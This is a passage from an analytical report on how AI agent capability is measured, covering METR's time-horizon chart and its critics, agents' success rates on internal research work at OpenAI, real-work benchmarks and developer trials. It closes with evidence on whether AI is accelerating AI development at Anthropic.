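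In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks from different fields. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model might complete day-long programming jobs and still fail at another task that takes a person a few minutes.

The method also depends on agents failing more often at tasks that take people longer, and in some fields human time hardly predicts failure. A time horizon means little where an agent is about as likely to fail short tasks as long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and agent failure in tests of video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant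 tasks.

The horizon for computer use seems to be much shorter than for software, but it also seems to be growing fast. Claude Opus 5 scored 44% on OSWorld 2.0, where the jobs take people a median of about 1.6 hours. If every job took 1.6 hours and *b* were between 0.6 and 1, the formula would give a horizon of a little over an hour, less than a twentieth of METR's 27 hours for software. The best agent's score in June, 20.6%, would give a horizon of between 10 and 25 minutes. The calculation ignores the spread of job lengths and the test's all-or-nothing scoring, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

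There is less evidence that growth has sped up in every field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, where answers are easy to check. Progress on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools, didn't speed up in the same way, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

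Even within software, the rate depends on who estimated the task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates of how long a programmer who already knew the project would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates are too low for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

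### Unrealistic tasks and unusual testers

The essayist Nathan Witkin rejects the whole measure in *Against the METR graph*. He calls the tasks contrived and the human sample "exceedingly small" and biased, and concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

Kwa and colleagues had already listed most of the ways their tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks limit the resources a person can use, and few include a penalty for mistakes. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they had improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR later found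 that success drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

METR therefore thinks its horizons are too long for real work but that the trend still holds. If real-work horizons are shorter by a constant factor, agents reach a given level of ability later but improve at the same rate. A tenfold difference is a delay of 3.3 doublings, which is about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 12 months if it doubles every 3.6. But Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the gap between the benchmark and real work is growing. If he is right, the benchmark also overstates how fast horizons are growing in real work.

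The people who set the times were skilled, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they did not know the code they worked on. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for the November tasks, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take somebody who knew the project between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

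Witkin's criticism of the sample size is stronger. On the tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR calculated lengths from those 286 alone. Leaving out people who gave up or got the task wrong makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the testers had been unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would have changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

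The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can affect it. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. The long tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

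### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus accepts the chart's construction for the sake of argument but objects to how people interpret it. A 50 per cent success rate is a low bar for software that people need to rely on. The tasks are also all software development, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. This takes a person about as long as a two-hour debugging task, but the two may not be equally hard for an AI.

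METR agrees that the horizon covers only its own kinds of task. It also publishes an 80% horizon, but a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, so a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is an assumption, and Marcus is right that nobody has the data to test it. The 80% horizon has at least grown quickly, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to about 4 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, according to Naam, a critic of the chart. METR changed its tasks in between, so part of that ninefold rise may not be real.

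Gregory Lewis raises a more general objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small step in score might be a large step in ability or the reverse. Answering questions such as whether progress is accelerating requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in ability. METR chose human time to provide one. Kwa and colleagues found that, within their own tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success.

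Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested how well that scale works on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers.

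The line relating how long a task takes a person to how difficult it is for an AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. A small improvement can move a model's horizon most of the way from 2 to 30 minutes, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30.

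Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. It predicted better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same results.

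They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted into minutes, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). So METR's chart seems to track ability well, and its steady line across the GPT-4 years is a fair picture of progress. But the labels in minutes are wrong, because horizons of 4 or 15 minutes in that period implied a bigger difference between models than there was.

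They also found that repeated attempts at one task agree more often than METR's statistical model implies. An AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task adds little information, so the best way to measure a model more precisely is to give it more tasks.

### The shortage of hard tasks

METR doesn't have enough tasks at the top of the scale. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In version 1.1, people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

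*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, shows how quickly the tasks ran out. Of the 19 software tasks in the collection that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the length at which it succeeds half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data. The fitted curve must extend past the tasks the researchers tested, and two or three tasks can change the estimate by many hours. This is why the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

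Marcus doesn't accept that models had exhausted the benchmark, because the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. This is a good reason to give more prominence to the 80% horizon, which lies well inside the data. But that horizon doesn't help much in judging how long a task the strongest models can sometimes finish, which matters for jobs where somebody can check the result and discard the failures.

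Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. That is more human time than the whole original study took, and it would be enough only if everyone succeeded. About half of the earlier attempts at the longer tasks failed. Researchers can save the money by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks take, but they would have few timed cases to correct the estimates.

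Human completion times are also becoming a less useful measure of task length. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A task's length can be measured in human time only if people can finish it to the required standard.

There is also no reason to expect the straight-line relation between human time and difficulty to continue beyond the tasks Nguyen and Fithian examined, which take up to about 30 hours. If difficulty flattens again for longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from 27 hours to several hundred. If it steepens, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with each new set of tasks, so that readers can tell a jump in ability from a flat stretch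 of the scale.

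## How well do agents do on real work?

Agents do much worse on the jobs that staff at AI companies give them than on METR's tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's newest tasks, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The gap depends partly on whose working time the two organisations count. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and the results are harder to check.

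### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, covers work that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates count only tasks that the agents finished on their own.

Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more from a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

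| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users (inference) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at writing code that a large system would depend on. They do well on coding tests, but inference code must run fast and fit a big existing system, and tests rarely cover all of that. Task length may also matter, since checking on a training run usually takes a person less time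 than writing inference code.

OpenAI used an AI classifier, not human graders, to judge whether each task had succeeded, a method it described in a September report. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as well as any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are. The success of a research plan can be harder to verify than that of a code change, so the remaining tasks lean towards those that are easy to check, which agents handle best. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

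The September report also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes assisted work can therefore be more than double the rate for agents working alone. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while its agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. This was possible partly because the definition of an intern allows for human direction.

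### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could produce the whole trend. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 22% in March to 60% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

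The September report has evidence of such a shift. Agent use grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which have some of the highest success rates. But according to the report, staff were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes some of that downward effect, so the reported improvement is probably somewhat too large. A shift toward easy work probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the share of easy work would have had to almost triple in seven months.

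Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Researchers probably wouldn't stop asking colleagues if the agents' answers were usually wrong.

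### Is the real horizon nine minutes?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure is based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

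Naam then compares these with the 80% horizons that METR's chart would predict, using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capability index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predictions are roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure.

The predictions are extrapolations. The last 80% horizon measured on METR's own tasks was about four hours, for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, and newer models would presumably widen the gap. So Naam is right that the gap is large, whichever benchmark figure is used.

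Much of the gap could come from whose time is measured, since METR times skilled people who are new to the code. Naam acknowledges METR's estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. METR found a 5-to-18-fold difference between its contractors and the code's maintainers, which would leave a gap of between twofold and sevenfold at OpenAI. This explanation works only if OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers. If they refer to a competent outsider, the gap is as large as Naam says.

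At the 50% level, knowledge of the code might explain the whole difference between the two horizons. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October, with the bands placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times longer, well inside the range of 5 to 18 times.

The 80% horizon is shorter partly because it is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail however short they are, because the request is unclear, a file is missing or a tool breaks. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the remaining requests. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about eight, but the 50% horizon by only about 40%. Such failures are common in offices but rare in METR's benchmark, because METR removes confusing and faulty tasks.

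Such failures are weak evidence of how difficult a problem an agent can solve, but they matter a great deal to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it. A good employee would often have asked what the request meant.

### Is the gap growing?

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only delay progress, by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

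The published success rates support this at 80%, but not clearly at 50%. Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. It grew to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but within the range of its earlier estimates. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones.

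This calculation is rough because each curve passes through only two points. The 80% horizons are the less reliable half of the result, since they lie far below the shortest band. Changes in the mix of tasks could also have distorted both halves. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models' ability rose while unclear requests and broken tools stayed about as common. Further training might not help much with those problems, but better scaffolds, clearer requests and agents that ask questions would.

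### Tasks that call for judgement

The OpenAI figures barely cover high-level planning, which made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced at the company between January and August. METR tested this kind of work directly in November, when Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that a program can't score.

In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

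METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings seem inconsistent with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each result needs an expert's time, and experts can disagree, so researchers can't collect the hundreds of scored attempts that the time-horizon chart relies on.

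OpenAI's staff reported similar weaknesses. They thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, although one researcher doubted that people would keep this advantage for long. TechRadar adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. This is a particular problem when there are no tests and a person has to find the mistakes by reading.

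### Freelance projects and professional documents

Two benchmarks from 2025 use work that people did for a living, and their results seem to contradict each other.

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers completed, including video games, architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The median project took a person about 11 hours, and the mean was nearly 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

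At launch the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, did so on nine (3.75%). Agents often failed in basic ways, such as delivering corrupted files, leaving out parts of the job, cutting videos short or drawing a building differently from one view to the next.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

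The two sets of launch results came from similar models, so most of the difference between them must come from the tests. GDPval tasks mainly involve making documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index includes many deliverables that a model must make in specialised software and then check by eye or ear. Its projects are also longer, and one missing file can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

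GDPval also supplies everything the worker needs in one request and asks for one result, whereas real clients leave things out and change their minds. When OpenAI shortened the prompts and removed some of the context, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had trouble working out what the task required. This resembles the failures that keep 80% horizons short. A GDPval score of 83% therefore means that a professional often can't find fault with the model's answer to a well-prepared question, not that the model could do 83% of the professional's job, much of which is preparing the question.

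The figures here for both benchmarks leave out the models of late 2026. The Remote Labor Index results are especially out of date because they cover agents from late 2025, before most of the recent gains in operating a computer.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

When deciding whether to accept a change, the maintainers of a software project look at more than whether it passes the tests, because they will have to work with the code afterwards. In 2025, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its changes passed the existing tests 38% of the time, but none was ready to merge. The agent usually got the main function right but left gaps in tests, documentation or code quality. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a change that passed the tests, compared with around an hour and a quarter to do the task from scratch, so these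 changes could still save time.

METR's larger review, published in March 2026, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which the best model now scores 95%. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. This shows that maintainers' decisions are inconsistent, and METR corrected for that in its estimate.

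The changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models may write code that maintainers like better. The review also measured only first attempts, but agents could revise rejected changes using reviewers' comments, as human programmers do. A company that lets them do this should see a higher acceptance rate, though each extra round takes the reviewer's time, which an automatic score doesn't count.

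### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known experiment on AI and real work measured people using AI, not agents working alone. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. For the AI tasks, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

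The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The finding that they misjudged the effect has held up better than the slowdown. It shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, even just after using it, so surveys in which staff estimate their own gains are weak evidence.

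The slowdown applied to people who knew their code very well. A tool that can do a task that takes a newcomer an hour saves less time for someone who can do it in ten minutes.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025, but the study had problems. AI now seemed to cut task time by 18% among developers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimated cut was only 4% for the larger group of new recruits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

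Some developers found AI too useful to give up and refused to join a trial that required them to do half of their tasks without it. Others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If a developer has ten tasks and withholds the three that AI would finish in a quarter of the time, the trial measures AI's effect on only the other seven. Many developers had also started running several agents at once. Someone who completes three tasks in the same two hours might record two hours for each, although the average is only 40 minutes per task.

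METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring how AI affects developers. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result for the tools of early 2025, but it shouldn't be used to describe the agents of late 2026.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most of the scores above are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent that has done a job correctly will do it correctly again. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

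The best models got about one easy question in seven wrong at least some of the time, and a single test would have missed most of those failures. A model that made random errors on 3% of attempts would score 86% if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide its worst performance.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Agents that work from screenshots must read the screen correctly at almost every step, so small error rates compound over a long job. Agents that read a page's underlying text or call a program directly avoid much of this risk.

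On METR's long software tasks, a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. These failures are easier to manage because users can learn which jobs to delegate. At OpenAI, for example, a researcher could delegate monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and handle the inference code themselves. When an agent fails at random on easy steps, users can protect themselves only by checking every result.

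## Are agents speeding up their own development?

Agents are almost certainly speeding up their own development, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to write training code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. In the best public estimate, METR judged in November 2026 that model capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret.

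### How the feedback loop works

An agent that helps with AI research helps to build the model that will replace it. The new model can do more of the research, so the one after that may arrive sooner. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they don't agree on what counts. METR avoids it as a technical term, according to a July note by two of its researchers (METR, 2026). Some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that does the whole job without people. Current AI development already fits the loosest definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems but has not reached full autonomy.

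Even if agents speed up their own development, progress may not keep accelerating, because better methods become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI methods makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the latest doubling took 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the next will take 10.4 months and the one after that 9. If each needs 1.8 times as much work, the next two will take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress will slow even though the agents keep improving.

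Nobody has measured either number well. METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. Its researchers list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or computing power, but find none of them overwhelming.

### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose agents make a share *s* of a researcher's work *a* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*, so the overall speed-up is

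1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*).

The work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and agents make it ten times faster, the project takes 55% of the old time (0.5 + 0.05), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of a researcher who spends half the day on other things, such as choosing what to test, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. To make the whole job ten times faster, agents would have to speed up more than 90% of it.

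The formula assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, only faster. Kwa (2026), in a note that others at METR partly dispute, argues that the mix has probably changed at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, total code output could at most have doubled. So researchers must be doing projects that use more code, perhaps by running ten experiments where they once thought hard about which one to run.

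Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model in which research output is proportional to *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5, where *C* is the amount of code and *N* the amount of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

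The eightfold figure is the weak point. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by the middle estimate, a factor of 1.8, the company's useful output rose about 4.4-fold and its researchers' output only about twofold. Agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a web page that displays the project's to-do list. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, for coding help alone.

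A laboratory also needs computing power to test its researchers' ideas, so its research speeds up by less than its researchers' output does. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers' output rises 2.8-fold and computing power stays the same, research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise in researchers' output.

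Computing power might be an even tighter limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that thinking and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In that case, no number of agents could speed up research very much with a fixed stock of chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR avoided many of these modelling problems by measuring the results. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning efficiency, records of computing power and headcount, the amount of code written, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens,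 which it used mostly for data analysis.

The main measurement is how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rise on the company's capability index. Since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for more kinds of error than the confidence interval does, and judges the true figure to be around 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible.

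The unreleased models matter because, as Zvi acknowledges, the public models alone could also fit a pattern in which capabilities jumped once with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. We could infer little about the future from a single jump. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more internal models between July and October. Their scores continued the steeper line, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

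METR is confident that training computation didn't cause the speed-up, because Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but not at a faster rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and stresses that this number is very uncertain. At 80%, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, and AI's help would raise that to about 1.9 times.

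Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to rely on METR's word that the hidden evidence supports its conclusion, which is stronger support than Anthropic's word alone because METR was free to disagree with the company and did.

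Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold that calls for stronger security and internal monitoring once progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold.

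### Was it really AI?

Anthropic's progress could have sped up for reasons unrelated to its agents. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speedup. This is compatible with METR's finding on training computation, because laboratories also spend money on experiments, staff, data and training environments. Anthropic's computing bill alone has grown many times over since 2023.

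However, rapid growth in spending doesn't by itself explain an acceleration. An input that triples every year adds about the same amount to progress each year, so the line on the chart stays straight. For the line to bend in October 2025, some input would have had to start growing faster at about that time. METR accepts that this may have happened and that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But METR reasons, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not have kept it going for a year. The public can't see how METR ruled out a longer-lasting rise in other inputs, so Imas and Garicano's explanation remains a serious alternative for at least part of the change.

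Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Suppose the industry's best models improve by 10 points a year and one company starts 5 points behind. If it catches up within a year, it improves by 15 points, 1.5 times as fast as the leaders, even if nobody's research has sped up. Copying also takes less work than inventing. In METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, an original improvement took about eight times as much work as a borrowed one for the same gain.

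The industry-wide estimate gives some support to this explanation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make later progress look too fast, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Catching up becomes a weaker explanation over time, because by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading companies and had few rivals left to copy.

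The measurement has other limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The measurement could also understate the improvement if agents soon take over more kinds of research.

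### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) approaches the estimate in reverse, asking how much faster researchers would have to work for total progress to double.

Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. Since the growth of training runs didn't speed up, better methods must account for the whole increase. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods supplied about 0.3 units of a yearly gain of 0.55. If the gain doubled to 1.1 and larger training runs still supplied 0.25, methods would supply 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. Cotra similarly estimates a 2.5- to 3-fold increase, but widens the range to 2- to 3-fold because METR's estimate is uncertain.

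New methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in a day, which is a stronger claim than having ten times the staff, because ten people who have to coordinate do less than ten times the work of one.

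In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model similarly estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and the median in March had been fourfold. But METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and because developers in its 2025 trial believed they were faster with AI when they were slower. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey with too few people and poorly chosen questions.

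Amdahl's law gives another reason for caution about the tenfold figure. A tenfold speed-up requires agents to speed up more than 90% of what researchers do, which must include much of the judgement that OpenAI's staff still think they exercise better than agents. If the speed-up of researchers is nearer Kwa's 2.5, something else must be contributing to the doubling at Anthropic. However, Kwa's estimate dates from July and uses data from the spring, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since then.

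### OpenAI's workdays

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. The public figures for OpenAI mostly measure how much its agents work. In mid-August 2026, the agents did 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Use has grown quickly since, recently doubling about every month by Epoch AI's estimate. If that continues, spending per researcher at list prices will rise eightfold in three months. OpenAI runs its own models, so list prices overstate its costs.

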